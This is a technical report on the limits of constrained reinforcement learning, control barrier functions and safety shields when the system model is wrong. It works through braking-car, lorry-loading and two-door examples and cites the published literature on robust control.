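# Limits of Constrained Optimisation, Control Barrier Functions and Safety Shields When the System Model Is Wrong

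## How a safety guarantee is built on a model of the system

Safe control means keeping an automatic system, such as a robot, an aircraft or a self-driving car, within stated limits while it does its job. This report covers three families of methods. Constrained optimisation trains a controller to maximise reward while keeping expected harm within a set limit. Control barrier functions and shields leave the controller unchanged and put a checking component between it and the machine. The mathematical proofs for all three apply to a model of the machine, which may be a set of equations, tables or a simulator. The real machine may differ from that model from the start or drift away from it later.

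A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards an obstacle 25 m ahead, and full braking reduces its speed by 8 m/s every second. The *state* of this system is the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. The *action* is the acceleration u, which can go as low as −8 m/s². A *policy* is a rule, written by a person or produced by a learning algorithm, that picks an action in each state. The *system model* is the mathematical description of how the state changes in response to actions. In this example, distance shrinks at rate v, speed changes at rate u, and u never drops below −8 m/s². The stopping distance under full braking, with deceleration a = 8 m/s², is therefore v²/(2a) = 400/16 = 25 m, so the car has just enough room to stop.

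*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of run-time safety methods, distinguishes the constraint set, which contains all states that are not yet failures, from the *safe set*, the smaller region from which the system can avoid failure indefinitely. For the car, the safe set is every state with d ≥ v²/16. A car 10 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set because no action in the model can prevent a collision.

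Now let h = d − v²/16, the distance in metres left after a full stop. In the model, h changes at the rate −v(1 + u/8). Full braking makes that rate zero, so a car that starts with h at zero or above and brakes fully keeps the same margin until it stops. The set of states where h is at least zero is therefore *forward invariant* under full braking, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. If the set contains no collisions, this property rules them out for all future time, which nobody could check step by step.

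### Three ways to hold the car to its limit

Constrained optimisation is applied during training. The designers write the task as a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), a decision problem in which the learner maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost within a budget. Suppose the car earns reward for arriving quickly, a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the trip, and the budget is 0.01 per trip. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and reward, runs many trips, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the policy until the average cost is within the budget. The trained policy then drives the car with nothing checking its actions. The budget limits collisions only to an average of at most one per hundred trips, over trips like those in training, so the car at 25 m may still collide.

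Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this average among the most popular ways to state a safety constraint, partly because the cost then has the same mathematical form as the reward. But an average can hide a wide spread. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) contains a toy problem in which each risky move brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage. A policy under a strict limit of five units does exactly five units of damage every time. If the limit is instead c units of *expected* damage, the best policy repeatedly takes the risky move with probability c/(1+c) until it happens to stop. With c = 5, this works out to no damage in one episode out of six, and ten units or more in nearly as many. Constrained methods also generally do not guarantee that the learner stays within the budget during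 training, according to Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which matters a lot if the training takes place on a real road.

A *control barrier function* (CBF) works at run time instead. It is a function of the state that is non-negative on the safe set, and a limit on how fast it may decrease determines which actions the car may take. We can use the h above. It may fall no faster than α·h, where the designer chooses α, here 1 per second. At 45 m and 20 m/s, h is 20 m, and the rule forbids any acceleration but lets the car coast. At the same speed, it requires braking of at least 4 m/s² at 35 m and the full 8 m/s² at 25 m. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that applies this rule many times a second and picks the permitted action nearest to the one the policy proposed, so a cautious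 policy's actions are left unchanged. The guarantee is a hard limit, meaning that h never goes below zero in the model. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) applies the same approach to a car following another, where the state includes the gap and both speeds.

A *shield* enforces the same kind of limit with a discrete model and a formal safety rule. For example, the model might divide the road into whole metres, speed into steps of 4 m/s and time into half-seconds, with the rule "never reach the obstacle while still moving". The computation works backwards from the forbidden cells. A car 3 m away at 8 m/s will reach the obstacle at 4 m/s even under full braking, so that cell is dangerous. The cell at 8 m and 12 m/s is also dangerous, because full braking leads to the first cell. The same reasoning rules out 15 m at 16 m/s, and then 24 m at 20 m/s. The cell at 25 m and 20 m/s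 is safe only if the car brakes fully, so the shield permits no other action there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this idea to reinforcement learning. Its shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses or replace unsafe actions afterwards.

A shield can act during training as well as deployment, and its guarantee depends on the model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In the first, designers model the environment as an opponent that always makes the worst move, which gives a hard limit like the CBF's. Where no action is safe against every possible move, they add probabilities to the model and permit an action only if the lowest achievable *exit probability*, the probability of leaving the safe set within a stated number of steps,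 stays below a threshold such as 5%. Some failures can still occur under this second version, even with a perfect model. Hsu and colleagues consider that acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but troubling for a car.

CBF filters and shields are both *safety filters*, components that check each proposed action and change it if it would endanger safety. Hsu and colleagues show that every such filter relies on a fallback, an action plan known to keep the system safe from its current state. For this car, the fallback is braking. The filter may never use it and only has to block any action after which braking would no longer work, so it depends heavily on the braking figure in the model.

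### What the proofs take for granted

A safety guarantee, as Hsu and colleagues describe it, states conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failure. They say that people misread guarantees when they object that these claim absolute safety and so set an impossible standard. The guarantee for the car depends on at least five conditions, and several of them are strict.

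The guarantee requires the model's dynamics to be accurate. If the model assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s² and the brakes deliver less, the calculated stopping distance of 25 m is too short. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues rank building and verifying such models among the most time-consuming tasks in designing a safety-critical controller.

The controller must also know the state. Suppose the range sensor reads 25 m when the true distance is 24 m. The filter orders full braking at the last moment it computes to be safe, which is 1 m too late, and the car reaches the obstacle at 4 m/s. Wabersich and colleagues assume throughout their tutorial that the state is measured directly and continuously. Hsu and colleagues assume perfect observation for much of their review, though they call it "always a simplification". Hsu and colleagues also prove one result for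 a robot that cannot see everything. The robot rejects any action that would stop it from braking to a halt inside space it has already confirmed to be free. It therefore need not know what lies round a corner, but it has to go slowly near corners. It must still know its own position exactly and never mark occupied space as free.

Actuators need enough strength, because a weak one can make the safe region much smaller than it appears. Wabersich and colleagues consider an upright pendulum of 2 kg and 1 m that may lean up to 0.3 radians, with a motor limited to 3 newton-metres. Beyond a lean of about 0.15 radians (calculated from their figures), gravity exerts more torque than the motor can, so the motor cannot hold the pendulum still in the outer half of the permitted range. Ames and colleagues deal with such limits by choosing an evading manoeuvre in advance, such as hard braking, and defining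 h as the smallest clearance the system would have if it began the manoeuvre now. For the car, this again gives h = d − v²/16.

The computation also has to finish in time. At 20 m/s, a car travels 2 m during a delay of a tenth of a second, so a car that could only just have stopped in time hits the obstacle at 5.7 m/s. A proof for a model with discrete time steps does not by itself cover the time between steps, and Hsu and colleagues warn that designers must deal with that separately. Heavy computation also weakens the first premise, because designers simplify the model to make it easier to compute with, and a simplified model is easier to get wrong. The computation needed to find the largest possible safe set by standard numerical methods grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. The best shields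 handle models with billions of states, but Könighofer and colleagues expect real applications to need far more.

Finally, the safe set must capture the real hazard. The car's h covers only one obstacle in one lane, so it does not account for a cyclist coming from the side. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a shield can keep the system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly.

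These premises affect the three methods differently. In a CBF filter or a shield, the braking figure is explicit, so an engineer can find and dispute it. In constrained optimisation, it is built into the simulator, which includes only the sensor readings and delays that the designers thought of. Proofs for constrained optimisation also require conditions on the learning process. Mestres and colleagues trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and both transferred from simulation to hardware. However, they report that the training did not meet some assumptions of their theorems, including the number of trial runs required per update. The robots' good behaviour is still evidence, but the theorems do not guarantee that behaviour.

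### Mismatch, shift and disturbance

People often file everything that can go wrong with a model under "uncertainty". Three cases are worth keeping apart.

*Model mismatch* is a difference between the system model and the real system, in dynamics, sensing, delay or actuator strength. Worn brake pads, for example, weaken braking at every stop, so the errors are all in the same direction and do not average out over many stops. A *random disturbance*, such as a gust from behind or a patch of loose gravel, varies from one stop to the next, and the model already allows for it. *Distribution shift* is a change in the situations the system meets, compared with those used to develop its model, policy or error bounds. For example, a car that still matches its model may move from daytime streets to unlit country roads, where obstacles come into view much later.

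A change in operating conditions can invalidate one safety guarantee but not another. Suppose a trained policy crashes in half of all cases where the obstacle first appears at 25 m, and never otherwise. If the obstacle appeared that late on one training trip in a thousand, the collision rate is 0.05%, well below the 1% budget. On roads where it appears that late on one trip in ten, the rate rises to 5%, although neither the policy nor the brakes have changed. A CBF filter with a correct braking model would still stop the car in time on every trip, as long as the obstacle first appears at least 25 m away. If it first appears at 20 m, the car is outside the safe set before the filter acts, so the filter's proof does not apply either.

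Hsu and colleagues do not draw these distinctions and put wind, motor wear and modelling error into a single disturbance term. This is reasonable for a worst-case guarantee, since the proof covers every disturbance within a stated bound, whatever its cause. The difficulty is then in choosing the bound. They mention the extreme case of a model in which the next state can be anything. Such a model fits every possible record of the system, but it is useless for keeping a car away from an obstacle, because under it no action rules out a crash. A bound narrow enough to let the car drive is an assumption about the world that can be false.

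Probabilistic guarantees are more vulnerable here. They typically treat disturbances as independent draws from one fixed distribution, which is a tolerable model of gusts but a poor one of worn brake pads. For filters produced by machine learning, Hsu and colleagues note that the available probabilistic guarantees assume the same distribution in training and deployment, so they no longer apply if the distribution shifts. Engineers try to limit this problem with an *operational design domain*, a written statement of the conditions (roads, weather, time of day) the system was designed for. This helps only if someone notices when the car is operating outside those conditions.

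A proof cannot show that its own premises are true, but engineers can calculate how much error a guarantee tolerates. For the car at 25 m it tolerates none, since a metre of range error or a tenth of a second of delay is enough to cause a crash. Engineers can also test the premises directly, by braking the car on a wet track and measuring the deceleration or by deliberately feeding the filter late readings, but they learn only about the conditions they thought to try. Service records from a large fleet can reveal problems nobody anticipated, such as bad repairs or pads that age faster in one climate than another. However, these records accumulate slowly, and the worst accidents are too rare to give many cases. Whether the safe set describes the right hazard is mostly for experts to argue over, because brake measurements cannot show that someone left the cyclist out of it.

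## Proofs for constrained optimisation and their dependence on the model

A CMDP consists of states s, actions a, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward r and a cost c for each step, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later steps count for less. Every policy π then has an expected reward and an expected cost:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] and C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ]

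The task is to maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where d is the budget. J(π) and C(π) are both expectations that depend on the transition probabilities, which are the system model.

### A price on cost

A common way to solve a CMDP is to turn the budget into a price. The algorithm introduces a number λ ≥ 0, the *Lagrange multiplier*, and scores each policy by J(π) − λ(C(π) − d). Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, describe a version that alternates between two updates:

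1. Hold λ fixed and find the policy with the highest reward minus λ times cost. This is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with no constraint.
2. Hold the policy fixed and add η(C(π) − d) to λ, where η is a step size. The price rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under, but never below zero.

Suppose the car from the previous section, with its budget of 0.01 collisions per trip and without discounting, has only two driving styles. The fast style earns 10 units of reward and collides on 3% of trips, and the slow style earns 8 and collides on 0.5%. Leaving out the λd term that both share, the fast style scores 10 − 0.03λ and the slow style 8 − 0.005λ, so the learner drives fast whenever the multiplier λ is at most 80. With η = 1,000, each fast round raises λ by 20 and each slow round lowers it by 5. Starting from zero, λ reaches 100 after five fast rounds. The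 learner then drives slowly for four rounds, until λ is back at 80, and from then on repeats a cycle of one fast round and four slow ones. The average collision rate over this cycle is 1%, which equals the budget, and no other mix of the two styles earns more without exceeding it.

The answer is therefore a mixture of policies. Liu and colleagues' algorithm also mixes the policies from many rounds. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, define running a mixture as drawing one policy at random at the start and following it to the end. Under this definition, one passenger in five would get the fast style for the whole trip, with a collision rate three times the budget.

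The proof that this procedure reaches the best policy depends on *strong duality*, which means that replacing the budget with the right penalty on cost leaves the optimal value unchanged. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) notes that ordinary CMDPs have this property and that penalty-based methods for them provably converge to the optimum. Such proofs usually also assume Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to have an expected cost strictly below the budget. For a problem with S states, A actions and H steps, Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes to return, with high probability, a policy within ε of the best reward and at most ε over budget. If the policy may not exceed the budget at all, the algorithm needs on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ is the gap between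 the budget and the expected cost of the lowest-cost policy. In a task of 100 steps with a gap of 10 cost units, this stricter guarantee takes about a hundred times as many episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even the stricter guarantee covers only expected cost in the environment where the learner trained.

There is no such guarantee during training because the penalty for violating the constraint starts too low and rises only after the learner has exceeded the limit. This is why the car spent its first five rounds at three times the permitted collision rate. The usual measure of violations can hide this. Liu and colleagues sum the excess over all episodes, so an episode below the limit cancels one above it. In the car's later cycle, the sum is zero even though every fifth round is far over the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour hold their own method to a stricter standard, *safe exploration*,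 which requires every policy the learner tries on the real system to meet the constraint.

### What a budget on the average permits

A policy that incurs a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 500 in the other 5% meets an expected-cost budget of 25, and so does one that incurs 25 in every episode. If they earn the same reward, the algorithm ranks them equally.

The budget does put some limit on bad episodes. Costs in this example cannot be negative, so if more than 5% of episodes cost 500, the average must exceed the budget of 25. But that limit is loose. To be sure that at most one episode in a million costs 500, the designers would have to lower the budget to 0.0005. The learner would then need millions of simulated episodes to encounter even a few of the events it is supposed to avoid.

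Discounting further weakens the guarantee. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds less than 1% as much to C(π) as one at the start, so a policy can meet its budget by postponing harm. Designers who care as much about late collisions as early ones need an undiscounted cost over a fixed number of steps, as Liu and colleagues use.

Whether an average is good enough also depends on who bears the risk. In their textbook *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski accept probabilistic guarantees for a call centre or an e-mail service, where a small failure rate leaves a small fraction of many users dissatisfied. They are doubtful about the same kind of guarantee for a pension fund, because each saver goes through it only once. Similarly, the owner of a large fleet can reasonably use an average to budget for scratched bumpers, but a passenger whose trip has a cost of 500 gains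 nothing from the other 95% of trips.

### Why optimisation exposes model error

Suppose a lorry may carry at most b kilograms and each crate weighs a kilograms, which the loader estimates as â. To carry as many crates as possible, the loader maximises the number of crates x subject to âx ≤ b, which gives x = b/â. The true load is then ax = b·(a/â), which exceeds the limit whenever a is greater than â. With a limit of 1,000 kg and an estimate of 50 kg, the loader takes 20 crates. If each crate weighs 51 kg, the lorry carries 1,020 kg.

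If the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the lorry is overloaded half the time. Better scales reduce the size of the overload but not how often it happens. With ten such limits and independent errors, the chance that all ten hold is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so at least one fails 99.9% of the time. If a single faulty scale produced all ten estimates instead, the limits would hold or fail together, and the chance of a failure would be a half.

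The trouble comes from going right up to the limit. A loader who stopped at 18 crates would stay legal even if each crate weighed up to 55.6 kg. Optimisation removes that slack because it adds nothing to the objective, and the constraint becomes *binding*, meaning that the solution sits exactly on the limit. The collision constraint was also binding in the car example, where the best mixture used the whole collision budget.

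Choosing among several options adds a bias. Suppose there are ten routes whose true cost is 10% over the budget, and a simulator misjudges each cost by a random amount. The optimiser rejects every route whose simulated cost is over budget, so any route it accepts is one whose cost the simulator underestimates. *SPiDR* (Qu et al., 2025) warns of a similar effect in training, where a policy may often visit regions that have low cost in simulation but high cost in reality.

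Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested how small data errors affect solutions to 90 problems from NETLIB, a collection of linear programs (optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints). They took the standard solution to each problem, slightly changed the coefficients that looked like measured quantities, and checked whether the solution still met the constraints. In 13 of the 90 problems, after changes of just 0.01%, the solution violated some constraint by more than 50% of its required value.

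Ben-Tal and colleagues examine PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints, in their textbook. One constraint requires a sum to be at least 23.4. In the standard solution, the positive and negative terms of that sum come to about 105,000 each (calculated from the solution they print), and the small difference between them just meets the requirement. If the coefficients are off by 0.1%, the negative total can grow by about 105, which is four and a half times the required 23.4. When the errors were random, with a maximum of 0.1%, the constraint failed half the time, as expected from the crate argument. The average shortfall, counting zero whenever the constraint held, was 125% of the requirement, so violations can be large as well as frequent.

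These results apply only in part to CMDPs. A CMDP can be solved by linear programming, but its transition probabilities appear in equality constraints, whose coefficients Ben-Tal and Nemirovski left unchanged in their study. If costs are never negative, very large positive and negative cost totals cannot cancel as they do in PILOT4. The binding constraint does carry over, but large overruns in a CMDP come mainly from small errors that repeat over many steps.

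### A broken budget with accurate simulators

Engineers who distrust their simulator often use *domain randomisation*. They train the policy on many simulators that differ in properties such as friction or mass, and require the average cost across them to be within budget. In a small CMDP constructed by As and colleagues, this method fails even though every simulator is close to reality.

The setting of this version of their example is invented. A robot chooses between a left and a right door. Either door may lead to a busy hall, where every step from then on earns 1 unit of reward and incurs 1 unit of cost, or to an empty hall, where steps bring neither reward nor cost. In every simulator, the left door leads to the busy hall with probability ½ + ε and the right door with probability ½. In reality, the probabilities are ½ + 2ε and ½ + ε, so each simulator's probabilities are off by only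 ε.

Let ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. The total discounted cost of being in the busy hall from the second step onwards is 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. In simulation, the left door has an expected cost of 0.55 × 9 = 4.95 and the right door 4.5. As and colleagues set the budget at the left door's simulated cost, 4.95. Reward equals cost here, so the learner takes the left door, which earns the most and uses the whole budget. In the real building, the left door has an expected cost of 0.60 × 9 = 5.4. The only policy that stays within budget there always takes the right door, at an expected cost of 4.95.

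Randomisation cannot help here, because all the simulators agree with one another and are wrong in the same direction. The construction works for any ε up to ¼, however small, so even very accurate simulators cannot guarantee that the constraint holds. But the overrun is 9ε, so it shrinks as the simulators improve, and at ε = 0.001 it is 0.009. The example disproves the claim that a policy within budget on accurate simulators will be within budget in reality, but it gives no reason to expect a large overrun in a short task.

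As and colleagues also prove that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus γL/(1 − γ) times the average mismatch. The mismatch is a distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, averaged over the situations the policy visits in simulation. L measures how sharply the expected future cost can change from one state to another. For the two doors, the extra term is 0.45, exactly the overrun. An engineer who knew this could lower the simulated budget to 4.5, and the learner would take the right door.

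But nobody can calculate the mismatch without data from the real system. SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues propose, instead measures the spread of the simulators' predictions of the next state and adds a multiple of it to the cost. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations in which the predictions differ widely. In trials, this approach kept a small race car and a four-legged robot within budget where ordinary domain randomisation did not. To justify using the spread as a substitute for the mismatch, the proof assumes that the real system is close to the average of the simulators and that the multiple is large enough. The method can miss errors that all the simulators share. If they all use the same wrong friction value, for example, that error does not widen the spread of their predictions.

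### Enforcing the constraint under the worst model

A *robust CMDP* replaces the single model with a set P of possible models, the *uncertainty set*, and requires the policy to stay within budget under every one of them. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, define two versions. Their R3C objective protects both reward and cost:

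maximise min over p in P of J(π, p), subject to max over p′ in P of C(π, p′) ≤ d

The other version, RC, considers the worst case only for cost and maximises reward under a single nominal model. In R3C, the worst model for reward and the worst model for cost may be different. For a car, for example, weak brakes cause the most collisions, while a weak engine loses the most time.

To train such a policy, R3C estimates the lowest future reward and the highest future cost that any model in P could produce from each state. It then uses the Lagrange multiplier method described above, but updates the multiplier using the highest cost, so the multiplier keeps rising as long as any model in P puts the policy over its cost limit. In simulated tests, policies trained this way handled altered physics better than policies trained without the worst case.

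Mankowitz and colleagues compute the worst case one step at a time, which requires assuming *rectangularity*, meaning that the worst transition can vary independently from one state and action to the next. For a car, that could mean weak brakes whenever an obstacle is ahead and strong brakes whenever a lorry is close behind, although a real car's brake pads would be equally worn in both situations. The assumption makes the computation manageable, but the resulting policy guards against combinations that no real car has.

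Sun and colleagues object that R3C's training has no convergence guarantee. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that the estimates converge when the policy and the Lagrange multiplier are fixed. However, every change of policy can change which model is worst, and the standard update they use to improve the policy does not account for this. Strong duality may also fail when there is a set of models, so even a robust version of the Lagrangian method might miss the best policy. Sun and colleagues' algorithm, *robust constrained policy optimisation*, therefore does not use a multiplier. In each round it searches P for the model that gives the current policy the least reward, and improves the policy against that model while keeping it close to the previous one. It then finds the worst model for the constraint and moves the policy to a nearby one that meets the constraint under that model. They prove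 bounds on the constraint violation and on the change in worst-case reward at every round of training. In large problems, though, the algorithm has to estimate the worst model by gradient descent, which may stop at a model that is not the worst.

Both methods leave the choice of P to the engineers, and the two-door example shows how that choice can go wrong. Suppose P contains every model whose probabilities differ from the simulator's by at most some margin. The real building's probabilities differ by 0.05, and the budget is still 4.95. The table gives the best policy in this example under a robust constraint for each of four margins.

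| Margin in the set | Policy chosen | Highest cost in the set | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left door always | 4.95 | 5.40 |
| 0.02 | left door 60% of the time | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| 0.05 | right door always | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| 0.10 | none qualifies | – | – |

With a margin of 0.02, the set is too small to include the real building. The proof is still correct for every model in the set, but the robot goes over budget. With 0.10, the set is so large that even the right door appears to exceed the budget, and the method finds no acceptable policy although a safe one exists. Ben-Tal and colleagues explicitly limit the guarantee, holding the decision maker responsible for the consequences only when the true data lie inside the chosen set.

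Robustness does not always worsen the objective much. For the NETLIB problems, protection against errors of 0.1% worsened it by less than 1%, which is small given how badly some of the unprotected solutions failed. The loss depends on the shape of the uncertainty set as well as its size. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, designed an antenna made of 40 rings that should pick up as little as possible from unwanted directions. The ordinary design had an unwanted sensitivity of 0.018 on paper. When they added random errors of up to 0.1% to the ring settings, the sensitivity rose to between 97 and 536. A design protected against every combination of such errors stayed near 0.110. Another, which left out extreme combinations on the assumption that they were too unlikely to matter, stayed near 0.065. They recommend this weaker protection only where there are strong reasons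 to think that the errors are random and that very large ones are rare, which would exclude errors caused by worn brake pads.

A policy that is safe under every model may not exist. Ni and Kamgarpour assume that one does, with some slack, and call this the *simultaneous Slater condition*. The assumption becomes stronger as the set of models widens, and with a margin of 0.10 it fails for the two doors. Where it holds, their algorithm can recover some of the lost reward. It prepares several policies in simulation, including one that is safe for all the training models. On the real system, it starts with that cautious policy and gradually mixes in better ones as it learns which model fits, while keeping every mixture within the constraint with high probability. The proof requires the real system to come from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so it does not cover a robot whose joints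 have worn beyond anything in training.

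## Proofs for control barrier functions and the effect of model error

A budget on expected cost concerns the average trip. A control barrier function restricts every single action, and the proof that it works takes only a few lines. It applies to systems of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where ẋ is the rate at which the state x changes. The term f(x) is the change that happens when the action u is zero, and g(x) is the effect of each unit of action. For the car, x is the pair (d, v). Without braking, the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed stays the same, so f = (−v, 0). The action affects only the speed, so g = (0, 1).

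By the chain rule, the barrier function h then changes at the rate

ḣ = L_f h + L_g h·u

The symbols L_f h and L_g h are *Lie derivatives*, the gradient of h multiplied by f and by g respectively. L_f h is how fast h changes when the action u is zero, and L_g h is how strongly u affects the rate of change. For h = d − v²/16, the gradient is (1, −v/8), so L_f h = −v and L_g h = −v/8. The rate of change of h is then L_f h + L_g h u = −v(1 + u/8), as in the first section.

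In this notation, the CBF condition is

L_f h + L_g h·u ≥ −αh

To see why this keeps the system in the safe set, multiply h by e^(αt). The product changes at the rate e^(αt)(ḣ + αh), and the condition makes that rate zero or positive. The product therefore never drops below its starting value h(0), which means that

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt)

The closer the system gets to the boundary, the more slowly h is allowed to fall, and on the boundary it cannot fall at all. So if h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, a property called forward invariance.

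The filter finds the permitted action nearest to the policy's proposal, u_prop, by solving

minimise ‖u − u_prop‖² subject to L_f h + L_g h·u ≥ −αh

This is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, which computers solve quickly. The car example doesn't need a solver, because the condition simplifies to u ≤ 8(αh/v − 1). The filter outputs the lower of the policy's proposal and this limit.

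### What a bounded error does to the guarantee

The filter calculates L_f h and L_g h from the system model. Suppose the true rate of change of h differs from the calculated rate by at most δ. An action that satisfies the condition in the model then guarantees only that

ḣ ≥ −αh − δ = −α(h + δ/α)

The quantity h + δ/α changes at the same rate as h, so the earlier argument applies to it directly. If it starts at zero or above, it stays there, and

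h(t) ≥ −δ/α

The system may leave the safe set, but it stays inside a slightly larger one, where h is at least −δ/α. Control theorists call this property *input-to-state safety*. The possible violation grows in proportion to the error. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) proves more general versions of this result for errors in the action and in the measured state.

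The inflated set contains states that the designers had ruled out. For the car, h = −2 m can mean that it is 2 m past the start of the obstacle. A designer who relies on the inflated set must therefore define the original set with at least that much margin. The bound δ must also hold at every moment. Gusts with no firm upper limit have no such bound, so the guarantee has to be stated as a probability of leaving the set.

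### The car with weaker brakes

Suppose worn pads reduce deceleration by 10% from what the model assumes at every level of braking, so full braking gives 7.2 m/s² instead of 8. Under full braking, h stays constant in the model but actually falls at 0.1v. At 20 m/s this error is 2 m/s, so with α = 1 per second the inflated set allows h to fall to −2 m.

If the car starts exactly on the boundary, 25 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, the filter immediately commands full braking. The car needs 400/14.4 = 27.8 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 7.2 × 25) = √40, or about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). If the obstacle were only a painted line, the car would stop 2.8 m past it, which is more than the 2 m the bound allows.

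The derivation is still correct, but its assumption that the filter's action always satisfies the CBF condition in the model no longer holds. After 10 m of braking, the car is travelling at 16 m/s, h is −1 m, and the condition requires braking at 8.5 m/s², but the brakes have *saturated*, meaning they are already at their limit. With unlimited brakes, the filter would have braked harder as h fell, and a numerical solution of the equations shows that h would have gone no lower than about −1.1 m.

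For a car that starts on the boundary, the impact speed is the initial speed times the square root of the fractional shortfall in braking. Because of the square root, reducing the shortfall reduces the impact speed less than proportionally. A 10% shortfall gives an impact speed of 6.3 m/s, and a 1% shortfall still gives 2 m/s.

Starting on the boundary is the hardest case. If the car instead approaches from far away at a steady 20 m/s and α is 1 per second, the filter starts braking 45 m from the obstacle. As h falls faster than the model predicts, the filter brakes harder, and for most of the approach it has braking power in reserve. In a numerical solution, the car leaves the safe set only after it has slowed to about 2.5 m/s, and it hits the obstacle at less than 1 m/s. With α = 10 per second, the filter doesn't start braking until 27 m, and the car leaves the safe set at nearly 19 m/s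 and hits the obstacle at about 5.9 m/s.

When the brakes are limited, α = 1 is safer here than α = 10, although the formula δ/α implies the opposite. The formula gives a maximum overshoot of 2 m with α = 1 and 0.2 m with α = 10, because it assumes that a filter with a larger α will correct harder once h goes negative.

### Gaps between the proof and the computer

The proof assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously, but a computer does so at intervals and holds each action until the next one. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that the filter then certifies only the first instant of each interval. At 10 Hz and 20 m/s, the car travels 2 m between checks. With α = 1 per second this matters little, since h can lose only about a tenth of its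 value in one interval. With α = 20 it matters a lot, because when the car is 26 m from the obstacle, h is 1 m and the condition lets the car coast. A tenth of a second later the car is 24 m away, h is −1 m, and it will hit the obstacle at 4 m/s even with perfect brakes. As a rule of thumb, α times the interval should stay well below 1.

The time taken to solve the quadratic program and to send measurements and commands adds to this. If the car samples at 10 Hz and has a further delay of 0.1 s, it may act on a measurement that is 0.2 s old, taken 4 m further back. A designer who knows the delay can have the filter predict the current state from the old measurement and the commands already sent. But that prediction uses the same system model, so worn brakes will make it inaccurate too.

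An error in the state estimate causes an error in the action, whose size depends on how steeply the filter reacts to the state. Nanayakkara and colleagues use this relation in their proof for state errors. For the car at 20 m/s with α = 1, a range error of 1 m changes the filter's limit on acceleration by 0.4 m/s². With α = 10, the same range error changes it by 4 m/s², half the assumed braking deceleration.

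A poor choice of h can also leave the filter with no influence at all. Suppose a designer wants the car to stay 5 m from the obstacle and sets h = d − 5. Then ḣ = −v, which does not contain the action. With α = 1 and a speed of 20 m/s, the condition holds at every distance above 25 m and fails at every distance below it, however hard the car accelerates or brakes. This h has *relative degree* two, meaning that one must differentiate it twice before the action appears, while the filter is designed for a relative degree of one. Including the speed in h, as d − v²/16 does, solves the problem for the car. Higher-order CBFs are built for functions with a higher relative degree.

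The mistake is harder to notice if the action drops out of the condition only in certain states. A common safe set is an ellipse in position and velocity. L_g h is zero at some states on its boundary, and the filter accepts any action there. In continuous time the system might pass through such a state in an instant, but a sampled filter holds the unsafe action for the whole sampling interval. Brunke and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 checks per second and a policy that always proposed an action of −0.1. The filter's output swung between −3.20 and 2.04, which is called *chattering*, and the system left the safe set. They saw the same on a small quadrotor.

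A follow-up by Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, shows that the problem is common, because if g is constant and the safe set is bounded with a smooth boundary, every contour of h inside the set has at least one state where the action drops out of the barrier condition. The paper proposes describing the safe set with several barrier functions, chosen so that the action influences at least one of them in every state. It also calculates how much to shrink the set to make the sampled version provably safe. In a simulation with two barrier functions and 10,000 checks per second, the shrinkage was less than 0.001, on a scale where each function peaks at 1. At 100 checks per second, the required shrinkage left some quadratic programs with no solution. The filter still behaved well at that rate without any shrinkage,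 so using several barrier functions helps in practice even when the safety proof doesn't apply.

A program with no solution is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one, since the car needs some command at every step. Engineers often add a *slack variable* s ≥ 0, which permits a violation at a price p:

minimise (u − u_prop)² + p·s² subject to L_f h + L_g h·u + s ≥ −αh and u ≥ −8

The program now always has a solution, but the invariance proof does not apply when s is above zero. For the worn car at 15 m and 16 m/s, the smallest possible slack is 1 m/s. If the penalty on slack is high enough, the program returns full braking, which is the best available action.

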